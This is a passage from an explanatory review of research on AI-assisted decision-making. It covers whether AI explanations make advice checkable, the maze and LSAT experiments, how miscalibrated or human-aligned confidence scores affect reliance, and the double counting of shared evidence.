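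Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, but reliance seemed to level off or fall when the wording was extremely persuasive. This fits the idea that the presence of reasons matters more than how forceful they are, though the exaggerated wording may also have put people off. In a further analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

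People's accounts suggest that they may respond both to an AI's apparent expertise and to what it writes. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a language model's analysis. Some said they deferred to the model as a reliable or expert source, while others said they changed their minds because of a detail it emphasised.

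An AI's record may add to its influence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared language models with human advisers and found that a history of helpful advice made the models more persuasive, but not the human advisers. True claims also had the clearest advantage over false ones when a human argued for them. If these findings hold more widely, a model that is usually right could be especially persuasive when it is wrong.

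*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes a recent experiment that contradicts the persuasion view. In it, 80 university students answered ten LSAT questions with an AI that was right on six. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5%. Students with explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2% instead of 62.5%). They also found the correct answer to more of the questions it got wrong (47.5% instead of 27.5%), whereas explanations that merely persuaded would have lowered that share.

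The students who saw the human-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study got only 55.5% right, so the difference may come from what the ChatGPT-5 explanations contained. But each version had only 20 students, and the AI was wrong on only four questions. A few explanations that happened to reveal the AI's mistakes could account for much of the improvement in spotting them.

Explanations by another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, brought no such benefit on visual puzzles in the same study. Students who saw them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest share of any group with AI help, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the match between explanation and task may matter. Readers can compare an argument about a written question directly with the text, but they first have to translate a description of a visual pattern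 back into shapes.

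## The view that explanations help when they make advice easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that much of the conflicting evidence about explanations arises because some are easier to check than others. On this view, an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and verifying must take less effort than solving the problem.

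A justification that the AI produced after reaching its answer is useful if the person can check it, even if it does not describe how the AI really reached that answer. A list of thousands of model weights is accurate but useless, because nobody can check it.

### A maze and an income

Suppose an AI predicts which of four exits a maze leads to. Someone who sees only the answer must either trust it or solve the maze, in which case the AI has saved no work. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall. Suppose solving a maze takes three minutes, checking a route takes 20 seconds, and the AI is right on eight mazes out of ten. Checking all ten routes and then solving the two mazes whose routes cross walls takes a little over nine minutes, compared with 30 minutes for solving all ten. If the person can solve 80% of mazes, including 80% of those the AI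 gets wrong, the expected score is 9.6 out of ten, compared with eight for the person or the AI alone.

An AI less accurate than the person could still help in this way, because the person would lose only the time needed to trace each wrong route.

In the income task, by contrast, the chart for a married salesman of 45 might show that marriage and long working hours raised the AI's estimate and few years of education lowered it. A participant can use the chart to judge whether those influences are plausible, but still has to weigh the same eight facts to decide whether the man earned more than $50,000.

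Charts and heatmaps sometimes expose an obvious mistake, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. First, an AI often makes mistakes for reasons that look sensible. Second, it can be right for a bad reason, so the person may reject a correct answer. Even someone who realizes the answer could still be right has to solve the problem from scratch.

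The same type of explanation can be easy to check on one task and not on another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle when a bridge opened, but highlighted praise can't settle whether a whole review is positive. Small changes to the question can also make an explanation harder to check. A valid route to an exit shows that the exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest route to every exit would help, though the person would still have to trust that no shorter routes existed.

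Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In 21, people with explanations did not outperform both the AI and people working alone. In three, they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The other five, including mazes, trivia and questions about Wikipedia articles, are the clear successes. Fok and Weld regard the explanations in all five as checkable.

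### The effort of checking

People may not bother to check an answer even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the reward for being right. In a simple version of this account, checking is worthwhile if the reward multiplied by the increase in the chance of being right outweighs the effort. If checking would raise accuracy from 80% to 95%, it is worth 0.15 cents when a correct answer earns one cent and 7.5 cents when a correct answer earns 50 cents.

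The researchers tested this account in five maze experiments with 731 crowd workers. In the first, 340 people chose among four exits with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only its suggested exit, and half also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The mazes ranged from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50.

In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They also got more mazes right, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. There was no clear difference in the small or medium mazes. The researchers suggest that people can easily solve a small maze themselves, so the route saves them little effort.

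The evidence that difficulty matters is weaker than this pattern suggests. On the researchers' statistical scale, the route reduced overreliance by about 1.7 in the largest mazes and 0.2 in the smallest. But the interval for the smallest mazes ran from −1.7 to 2.2, so the true reduction there could have been as large as in the largest mazes.

The evidence about the effort of reading an explanation is stronger. Another 170 people saw the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of a line. In both medium and large mazes, they accepted wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the line. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no route, which counts against the idea that merely offering reasons makes people trust an AI more.

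In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject advice they know to be wrong. The finding has little practical use, because an AI that could mark its own mistakes could avoid making them.

In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. In the fifth, people could give up part of their pay to see the AI's route. They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a drawn route than for written directions.

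These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance without a delay or other measure to make people think first. But the conditions were unusually favourable, since every maze had a definite answer and every wrong suggestion came with a visibly impossible route.

### Arguments and evidence

In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations probably did little to make the AI's advice easier to check. The 27 students had to work out the rules behind a grid of pictures and choose the missing picture from eight options. They answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, which was either a few lines of reasoning or a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI.

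The AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37% to about 50%. The explanation then raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but not their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of their answers were correct both before and after the explanation. To check a claim about the rules, a student has to work through the grid again, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle.

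A second experiment gave 100 other students harder puzzles and an AI that was right on six out of ten. Students working alone got 24.6% right. Those with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and it made no significant difference whether they saw only the answer or also a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities. The researchers calculated that confidence-based routing would have got 69.5% right by using the AI's answer when its confidence in its first choice was well above its confidence in its second, and the student's answer otherwise. They did not test this rule on new students, but the result suggests that when people cannot easily check an answer, deciding for them when to use it may work better than showing them more information.

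The large benefit of ChatGPT-5's explanations on LSAT questions fits the checking view. However, the LSAT and puzzle experiments used different AIs as well as different tasks, and the human-written arguments helped much less on the same LSAT questions. A written task may make checking possible, but people still need to be able to see the flaws in the argument.

*AI, Take the Wheel* studied people with more knowledge and a stronger motive to win. It followed 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, who competed with AI systems as teammates. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs before making a final choice. The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two AIs' answers would have given 77.6%.

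Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI answered carbon with 93% confidence. Its method was right, but its arithmetic was wrong. Anyone who knows that boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9 can see that the answer is number 7, nitrogen.

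The researchers also measured 57 features of the explanations. Only one, how well an explanation used evidence from the question, was among the best predictors of both whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. Teams also tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks, which were a poor guide to correctness, so they may have responded partly to the appearance of evidence. The researchers did not vary the explanations, so the AIs that cited clues may have been better or had easier questions.

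*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared evidence and argument in a controlled experiment. Participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of these facts were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs were about as accurate as people with the whole article, but people with the explanations missed more errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that make checking easier, such as links to sources, from features that make an answer seem more authoritative.

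Presentation can also make an argument easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people were better at finding mistakes in a language model's reasoning when they could step through it interactively than when they read it as ordinary text. They did best when the display showed the reasoning as a graph.

### Checking without knowing the answer

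Checking can help even when a person and an AI make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with heavy overlap, a doctor who could only choose between the two original diagnoses would get at most 77 of 100 patients right. Suppose the AI supports each diagnosis with a finding the doctor can look up, such as a recorded fever. By checking these findings, the doctor catches 15 of the AI's 25 mistakes but also wrongly rejects three of its 75 correct diagnoses. Every patient has either a cold or flu, so rejecting one diagnosis means choosing the other, and the doctor gets 75 + 15 − 3 = 87 right.

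The doctor in this example needs to know enough to recognise a bad reason for the answer, but does not need to know the answer beforehand. Fok and Weld compare this to research by Laughlin and Ellis (1986) on groups solving mathematical problems. A group could succeed with only one member who had the right answer, provided that member could demonstrate the solution and the others knew enough to recognise that it was correct.

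When there are more than two possible answers, a person who spots an AI's mistake still has to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether it is right. Alone, Avery is right on 80% of images and Blake on 50%. With the AI, they still have to classify the other 90% of images themselves, so Avery's accuracy rises only to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's to 55%. These figures assume that their errors are independent of the AI's. If Blake already classified correctly alone every image that the AI gets right, even perfect checking would leave Blake at 50%.

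Overlap between human and AI errors therefore still matters, unless discovering a mistake leads the person to try again, order a test or ask a colleague. When neither the players nor the AIs were right at first, the quiz teams still reached the correct answer in 5.5% of cases. These successes helped bring teams' final accuracy slightly above 81.2%, the share of questions on which at least one of the original answers was right.

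Shared mistakes also give people less reason to check. In 31 cases, a quiz team was wrong, one AI agreed with it and the other AI had the right answer. The teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 3.9% of all cases in which they were wrong and an AI could have helped. In the example with heavy overlap, the doctor and the AI agree on the wrong diagnosis for 23 patients, so the doctor would have to check even when nothing seemed wrong.

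The maze experiments don't show how serious this problem is. Participants saw the AI's suggestion before solving the maze, so they had no answer of their own for it to confirm. The researchers also did not measure which mazes each person would have got wrong without the AI.

### Predictions that nobody can check yet

A loan officer cannot check today whether an applicant will repay a loan over the next five years. Two applicants may have identical records and receive the same prediction, yet one repays and the other defaults. No explanation based on those records could show which prediction was wrong. For this reason, Fok and Weld expect explanations to be of limited use for predicting loan defaults or reoffending.

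Fok and Weld also argue that researchers should judge reliance on such predictions differently. Under the usual definition, a person overrelies on the AI whenever they follow it and it turns out to be wrong. They prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate if it was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could have known. For example, if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person makes a good decision by following the AI when unsure, even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

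The person must then rely mainly on the AI's record. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence of clinical validation. A record can also show which predictions need closer attention. If an AI almost never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses problems, a user can accept its warnings and look more closely at the cases it clears.

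People can still check some parts of a forecast. A loan officer may see from a payslip that the AI used the wrong income for an applicant. The officer can correct that mistake, but still won't know whether the AI has given income the right weight.

### Judging in advance what is easy to check

The theory becomes circular if researchers call an explanation easy to check only after it has helped. Fok and Weld classified the explanations in their list after the results were known. Vasconcelos and colleagues had a similar problem with a study they ran before the maze experiments, which tested highlighted answers in Wikipedia articles. Such highlights should be among the easiest explanations to check. They expected the highlights to help more with five paragraphs than with one, but saw no large effect and stopped early. They later suggested that five paragraphs were still easy to skim, and many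 participants did say they had skimmed or searched the text. That is plausible, but it also shows how easily researchers can fit the theory to a disappointing result.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure how checkable an explanation is. Raters judge whether an AI's answer is correct, with and without the AI's justification. The researchers divide the answers into four groups, according to whether the AI was right and whether raters judged the answer correctly without the justification. The score is the share of correct judgments with the justification, averaged over the four groups. This gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, however accurate the AI is.

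On competition mathematics problems, 19 undergraduates judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Zhu and colleagues then used language models as raters to compare many more justifications. More accurate AIs did not produce justifications that were easier to check, and their wrong answers were often harder to detect. Adding information from outside the justifications, such as fact-check results, helped, but rewording them did not.

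The finding on rewording seems to conflict with the maze experiments, in which a drawn route worked better than written directions with the same content. This may be because reading takes a language model little effort, so its judgments may not reflect reductions in effort that matter to people.

A fairer test of the theory would measure how hard it is to check the AI's answers before anyone knew whether the explanations improved decisions. One group could solve the problems alone while another checked the AI's answers with different explanations, and the researchers could record both groups' speed and accuracy. They could then use these results to predict which explanations would help a third group make decisions. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* recommends a similar approach, in which researchers first specify how people will use an explanation and work out the range of performance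 the task allows. If the explanations that made checking fastest and most reliable did not improve the third group's decisions, even though the task left room for improvement, there would be good reason to doubt the theory.

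## The view that confidence scores carry the wrong signal

A doctor can check whether a patient had a fever, but not whether a diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right. The doctor has to take a confidence score largely on trust, so a misleading one can do harm that nobody notices. Some scores mislead because they are miscalibrated, but even perfectly calibrated scores may be badly wrong for the patients a particular doctor is unsure about, because they are right only on average.

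### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in all three groups, and people alone were right on about 65%. The groups differed only in the AI's average confidence score, which was 70% in one, 80% in another and 60% in the third. Participants judged ten practice photographs and then 30 more, and never learned which answers were right.

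Most participants did not notice when the scores were wrong. When asked whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of people with the underconfident one answered correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing.

In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 other people beforehand which kind of AI they had, and showed them the right answers during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem. The published rates give these averages per participant over the 30 photographs:

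| AI's scores | Participants told? | Mistakes corrected by switching to the AI's answer | Right answers given up | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 points |
| Overconfident | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 points |
| Underconfident | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 points |
| Calibrated | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 8.0 points |
| Underconfident | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7.0 points |

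The figures for right answers given up assume that people who changed an answer always changed it to the AI's.

Overconfident scores made people give up more right answers without helping them correct more of their own mistakes. Underconfident scores mainly made them correct fewer mistakes. Telling people about the overconfidence halved the number of right answers they gave up, but they also corrected fewer mistakes, so their accuracy hardly changed. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 out of 7, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

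Someone who knew that every score was ten points too high could subtract ten. The warning may have made this harder, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A more precise warning might have worked better.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26%. Participants in the main study had help from a simulated AI that was right on ten puzzles and labelled its confidence as high, medium or low. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the researchers considered the AI's confidence calibrated, and by 2 points where they considered it miscalibrated.

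The researchers called an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated otherwise. But calibration is a property of many predictions together. If a calibrated AI gives ten answers 30% confidence each, about three of them should be right, yet the researchers' definition would count those three as miscalibrated. In effect, the experiment compared eight puzzles on which the confidence label correctly suggested whether the answer was right with seven on which it was misleading. Most miscalibrated systems would fall between these extremes. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the difference.

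Participants' ratings suggest that they would not have demanded better confidence scores. They rated the AI's usefulness at 2.21 out of 4 on the calibrated puzzles and 2.09 on the miscalibrated ones. The gap was much larger between high confidence (2.48) and low confidence (1.87). An AI could therefore seem more useful just by reporting higher confidence.

### How a few bad scores damage trust

People who discover that confidence scores are unreliable may keep distrusting them after the problem is fixed. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to ten cents on their judgment. They then found out whether they had won. The researchers invented the facts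 behind the questions, so participants could judge the answers only by the confidence scores.

In ordinary rounds, the AI's correct answers had confidence scores of 45% to 85% and its wrong ones 20% to 55%, so any answer above 55% was correct. One group saw only ordinary rounds. A second group saw ten ordinary rounds, then five in which the AI was wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. The first group bet about 7 cents a round on average, and the second about 5. After the five bad rounds, the second group earned about 4.0 cents a round, compared with 5.2 for the first. A third group, which had five bad rounds in which the AI was right with very low confidence, earned 4.2.

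The damage grew with the number of confidently wrong answers. From the 19th round on, people who had seen none earned 207 cents, while those who had seen one or three earned about 190, those who had seen five earned 158, and those who had seen nine earned 118. People's judgement recovered sooner than their willingness to bet. In the last 20 rounds, those who had seen five confidently wrong answers judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had seen none, but they bet 5.3 cents instead of 6.8.

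Distrust also spread from one topic to the other. When the AI was confidently wrong only about mathematics or only about trivia, people bet less on both kinds of question afterwards, though the drop was larger for the kind the AI had got wrong.

The game took less than seven minutes on average, so it cannot show how long distrust would last in a hospital. Participants' caution was also partly reasonable, because a rule that had always worked then failed five times in a row, and they could not know whether it would happen again.

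### When a miscalibrated score helps

Despite these experiments, calibrated scores may not always be the best ones to show. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that making an AI seem more confident than it was could improve people's decisions, a result Fregosi and colleagues discuss. People often misread probabilities, and may give a score of 70% less weight than it deserves. Exaggerating the score can compensate for this. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the 2022 study did not look at how miscalibration affects people over time, so the benefit might fade once users notice the AI being confidently wrong.

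Scores that are too cautious can also be useful, though for a different purpose. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Almost half of their early estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%, although they were right only about 70% of the time. They then practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time before judging 120 images without it.

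One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw calibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the classifier's answers. Only the first group became better calibrated. The average gap between their confidence and the true frequency shrank by 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in all three groups, so people seem to have learned from the cautious scores to be less certain, but not to recognise the cells any better than the other groups did.

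This probably worked because the novices were overconfident and the classifier's scores were not. In general, people's confidence in their own answers seems to move towards the AI's. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that this shift persisted after people stopped using the AI, and that it could make most users' confidence less well calibrated.

### How calibrated scores can mislead

In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the confidence scores matched the AI's accuracy overall, but people who saw them did not make better decisions. One possible reason is that scores can be right on average and still be misleading for some of the cases a person is unsure about.

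Suppose 40 patients each have either a cold or flu. Before seeing the software's score, the doctor is either less or more confident that a patient has flu. The software then gives flu a 40% or a 60% chance. Each combination covers ten patients, and the table shows how many of the ten have flu:

| | Software gives 40% | Software gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor less confident | 6 | 3 |
| Doctor more confident | 2 | 9 |

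The software is perfectly calibrated, since 8 of the 20 patients given 40% have flu, as do 12 of the 20 given 60%. The doctor's confidence is informative too, because 11 of the 20 patients about whom the doctor is more confident have flu, compared with 9 of the other 20. But among the patients about whom the doctor is less confident, those with the lower software score are twice as likely to have flu as those with the higher score.

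The best possible rule picks the more common illness in each of the four groups. It gets 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 30 patients right, or 75%. Under this rule, a less confident doctor would have to diagnose flu when the software gives 40% and a cold when it gives 60%, which hardly anyone would think of doing. A doctor who treats a higher score as a stronger reason to diagnose flu has three options for the 20 patients in these two groups. Diagnosing a cold every time gets 11 right, diagnosing flu every time gets 9, and diagnosing flu only at 60% gets 7. The doctor can get at most 17 of the other 20 patients right, so the highest possible total is 11 + 17 = 28, or 70%.

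Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that there are infinitely many situations in which anyone who always treats higher confidence, their own or the AI's, as a stronger reason to expect an outcome does worse than the best possible rule. This happens even though the AI's scores are perfectly calibrated and the outcome is more common when the person is more confident in it.

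The proof depends on the probability above which it is better to act as if the patient has flu. If F is the cost of diagnosing flu in a patient who has a cold, and M is the cost of missing a case of flu, this threshold is

c = F / (F + M)

The threshold c is 0.5 when both mistakes are equally harmful. Suppose two groups of patients differ only in one party's confidence, and the probability of flu is below c in the group with higher confidence and above c in the other. The best rule diagnoses flu only in the group with lower confidence, but a doctor who trusts higher values more will never do that, so some loss is certain. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because it only requires each score to match the rate of flu averaged over all levels of the doctor's confidence. A reversal is harmless if both probabilities are on the same side of c. For example, if 70% of one group and 90% of the other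 had flu, flu would be the better diagnosis in both, whichever had the higher score.

More accurate software would not necessarily solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that a higher score may deserve less trust than a lower one even if both are the exact probabilities given everything in the patient's record, because the doctor's own confidence may depend on things that are not in the record.

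### Human-aligned confidence

AI confidence is human-aligned if the outcome is never less likely when either the AI's or the person's confidence is higher and the other's is unchanged. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that, in this case, a person can make the best possible use of the two confidence values while always trusting higher values more.

Small violations do limited harm. If the largest reversal is α, the best such rule loses at most 2.5α in accuracy, so a reversal of 2 percentage points lowers accuracy by at most 5 points. The limit is very loose for large reversals. In the example with 40 patients, the largest reversal is 40 points, from six patients in ten to two in ten. The limit is then 100 points, while the actual loss is 5.

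One way to produce human-aligned scores is to calibrate them separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the doctor would first report how confident they were. For a less confident doctor, the software would show 60% instead of 40%, and 30% instead of 60%. For a more confident one, it would show 20% instead of 40%, and 90% instead of 60%. A doctor who then diagnosed flu whenever the score was above 50% would get 30 patients right, the most anyone could. But the software would need records of many past patients at each level of the doctor's confidence, and the doctor would have to give an opinion before seeing the score.

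To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions that 471 people had made in an earlier study. The tasks were dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and predicting incomes. On average, people moved towards the AI's answer more when its score was higher, as the theory assumes. The scores were almost perfectly aligned for recognising cities and least aligned for predicting incomes, where the largest reversal was about 30 percentage points. Recognising cities was the only task in which people using the AI did better than the AI alone.

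This fits the theory, but there were only four tasks, and they differed in many other ways. Each task also had only about 32 different items, which the analysis divided among eight bands of AI confidence. With about four items per band, one or two odd items could have produced a reversal. Still, the result for incomes suggests another possible reason why scores did not help Zhang and colleagues' participants, who had a very similar task. This explanation is tentative because they used a different AI.

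### A card game with adjustable alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then controlled the alignment themselves in an experiment. Participants played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, stated how confident they were that a randomly drawn card would be red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. Each right guess earned 12 pence. Of the 703 people recruited, about 400 played in one of four groups, and the rest provided data for recalibrating the AI.

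Each of the AI's confidence values came with two piles of cards, one with more red cards than the value implied and one with fewer by the same number, so the AI was calibrated by design. The researchers changed the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Suppose the AI gives red a 62% chance, and one pile has 50 red cards while the other has 30. In the least aligned group, the cards participants saw were biased towards black if they came from the redder pile and towards red if they came from the blacker one. With a bias as strong as the experiment's, about 11 of the 21 cards they saw would be red for the redder pile and about 15 for the blacker one, so they would be more confident of red when red was less likely.

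The largest reversal was 20 percentage points in the least aligned group, 6 points in a group that saw unbiased samples, and 10 points in a group that saw samples biased in the opposite direction. When their first guess was not the more common colour in the pile, people in the two better-aligned groups switched to that colour at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the least aligned group. Better calibration cannot explain this difference, because measured calibration error was lowest in the least aligned group.

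The theorem also explains little of the difference between the groups. The researchers calculated the highest accuracy that people could have reached while always trusting higher confidence values more, and it was nearly the same in every group. Participants in the least aligned group did worse mainly because they fell further short of that maximum.

Part of the reason may be that the biased samples also made people's mistakes overlap with the AI's. In the example, the blacker pile has only 30 red cards out of 65, but both the 15 red cards on display and the AI's 62% point to red. A participant who guesses red gets no warning from the AI. An unbiased sample would typically show nine or ten red cards, so a participant would be more likely to guess black and disagree with the AI. People's first guesses did disagree with the AI more in the better-aligned groups. The 15-point difference could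 therefore come from better alignment, more distinct errors, or both.

The fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw cards biased in the same way as the least aligned group, but with AI scores that the researchers had recalibrated for each level of participants' confidence. This reduced the largest reversal from 20 to 12 points. Participants' final choice was the better colour about 2 percentage points more often, whether or not they had chosen it first. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess was the better colour and weak when it was not. Recalibration seems to help, though only a little in this game.

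### Learning to use the scores

Alignment might also make it easier to learn how to use an AI's scores. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) calculates how much easier in terms of regret, the value a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knows the best rule from the start.

Suppose a doctor has four levels of confidence and the software has 13 possible scores. If a higher score can sometimes mean that flu is less likely, the doctor has to learn separately what to do in each of the 52 combinations. If the scores are aligned, the doctor needs to learn only four cut-offs, the score above which to diagnose flu at each level of confidence. With H levels of human confidence and B possible AI scores, the researchers proved that without alignment, regret can grow at least in proportion to √(H·B·T), however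 the person learns. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to the order of √(H·T·log T), which does not depend on the number of AI scores.

They then ran learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster than one that did not, except on the income task, even though none of the scores were perfectly aligned. These algorithms needed only the part of the definition of alignment about the AI's scores, which held approximately for nearly all the data outside the income task.

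This could help explain the card game, where people did worse than they could have and had only 24 rounds to learn. But the learners in this study were algorithms, and people may learn differently. The theory also assumes that the learner always finds out the right answer, whereas a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Why alignment does not require shared errors

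Human-aligned confidence is compatible with the proposal that AI helps most when its errors are distinct from the person's. Alignment concerns only the order of the probabilities, requiring that flu never becomes less likely as the person's or the AI's confidence in it rises. The AI doesn't have to think as its users do, and alignment doesn't limit how often the AI and the person are wrong about the same patients.

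An AI can be perfectly aligned with a person and still make very distinct errors. Suppose a doctor is sure about 20 of 40 patients and right about 19 of them, but can only guess about the rest. The software gives each of the 20 patients the doctor is sure about a 50% chance of flu. It gives each of the other 20 either a 5% or a 95% chance, and is right about 19 of them. The two are perfectly aligned because flu is never less likely when either one is more confident that a patient has it. The doctor and the software would each get about 29 patients right alone, but together they can get 38 right if each decides the cases it is sure about.

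Alignment without distinct errors is worth little. Software that simply repeated the doctor's own confidence would be perfectly aligned and completely useless.

Errors can also be distinct when the scores are misaligned. In the earlier example, a doctor who diagnosed flu only when more confident would get 22 of the 40 patients right, and the software alone would get 24. They would both be wrong about the same seven patients, about as many as expected if their errors were independent. Misalignment loses two correct diagnoses among the ten patients for whom both the doctor and the software lean towards a cold, because six of those ten have flu. A better way of settling disagreements would not recover them, because the doctor and the software agree about these patients.

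How much a person and an AI could gain by combining their answers therefore depends on how distinct their errors are. Alignment affects how much of that gain people can achieve by trusting the AI more when its confidence is higher.

### Where the two goals could conflict

The knowledge that makes a doctor's errors distinct from the software's can also cause misalignment. Suppose some patients have taken medicine that lowers a fever, and only the doctor knows. The software may treat a normal temperature as evidence of a cold, and the doctor can correct the mistake. But a low score then means something different for these patients than for others. If they make up much of the group about whom the doctor is unsure, the scores for that group could rank its patients in reverse order. A hospital that chose software only for its distinct errors might therefore end up with scores that its doctors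 misread. To check for this, it would have to record the doctors' confidence as well as their answers.

Developers could also pursue alignment by training an AI to imitate people's judgements. This might make its confidence rise and fall with theirs, but it would probably also teach the AI their mistakes, so that its errors were no longer distinct. Nor does imitation reliably produce alignment. The AI in the four earlier tasks was trained on people's labels, and its scores for incomes were still badly misaligned.

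Scores that were aligned at first may not stay aligned. *As Confidence Aligns* found that people's confidence moved towards the AI's. If this happens, their confidence becomes a poorer guide to what they know and the AI does not. Scores calibrated last year for each level of a doctor's confidence may no longer fit that doctor. The doctor may also catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, because independent doubts are most useful when the AI is wrong.

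Recalibrating scores to each person's confidence can also lead people to count their own doubts twice. When the software shows a less confident doctor 30% instead of 60%, the lower score already reflects the doctor's doubts. A doctor who doesn't know this may lower the estimate again because of them.

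## The view that people double count evidence they share with the AI

An AI's advice often rests partly on evidence that the person has already used. A doctor may look at a flu test, form an opinion, and then see a prediction from software that used the same test result. A doctor who treats the prediction as fresh evidence counts the test twice. Economists call this correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of advice as independent when they share some evidence. It can lead people to make mistakes even when the AI's advice is accurate and perfectly calibrated.

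### One test result counted twice

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, because each independent clue adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A diagnosis with probability p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 50% chance has log-odds of 0.

Suppose colds and flu are equally common among a doctor's patients. The doctor's own examination is worth 1.5 in log-odds, which means it points to the right illness 82% of the time. A test result is worth 1.0 and is right 73% of the time, and the two go wrong independently. Out of 100 patients, they do about this well:

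| Examination | Test | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 22 |
| Wrong | Right | 13 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

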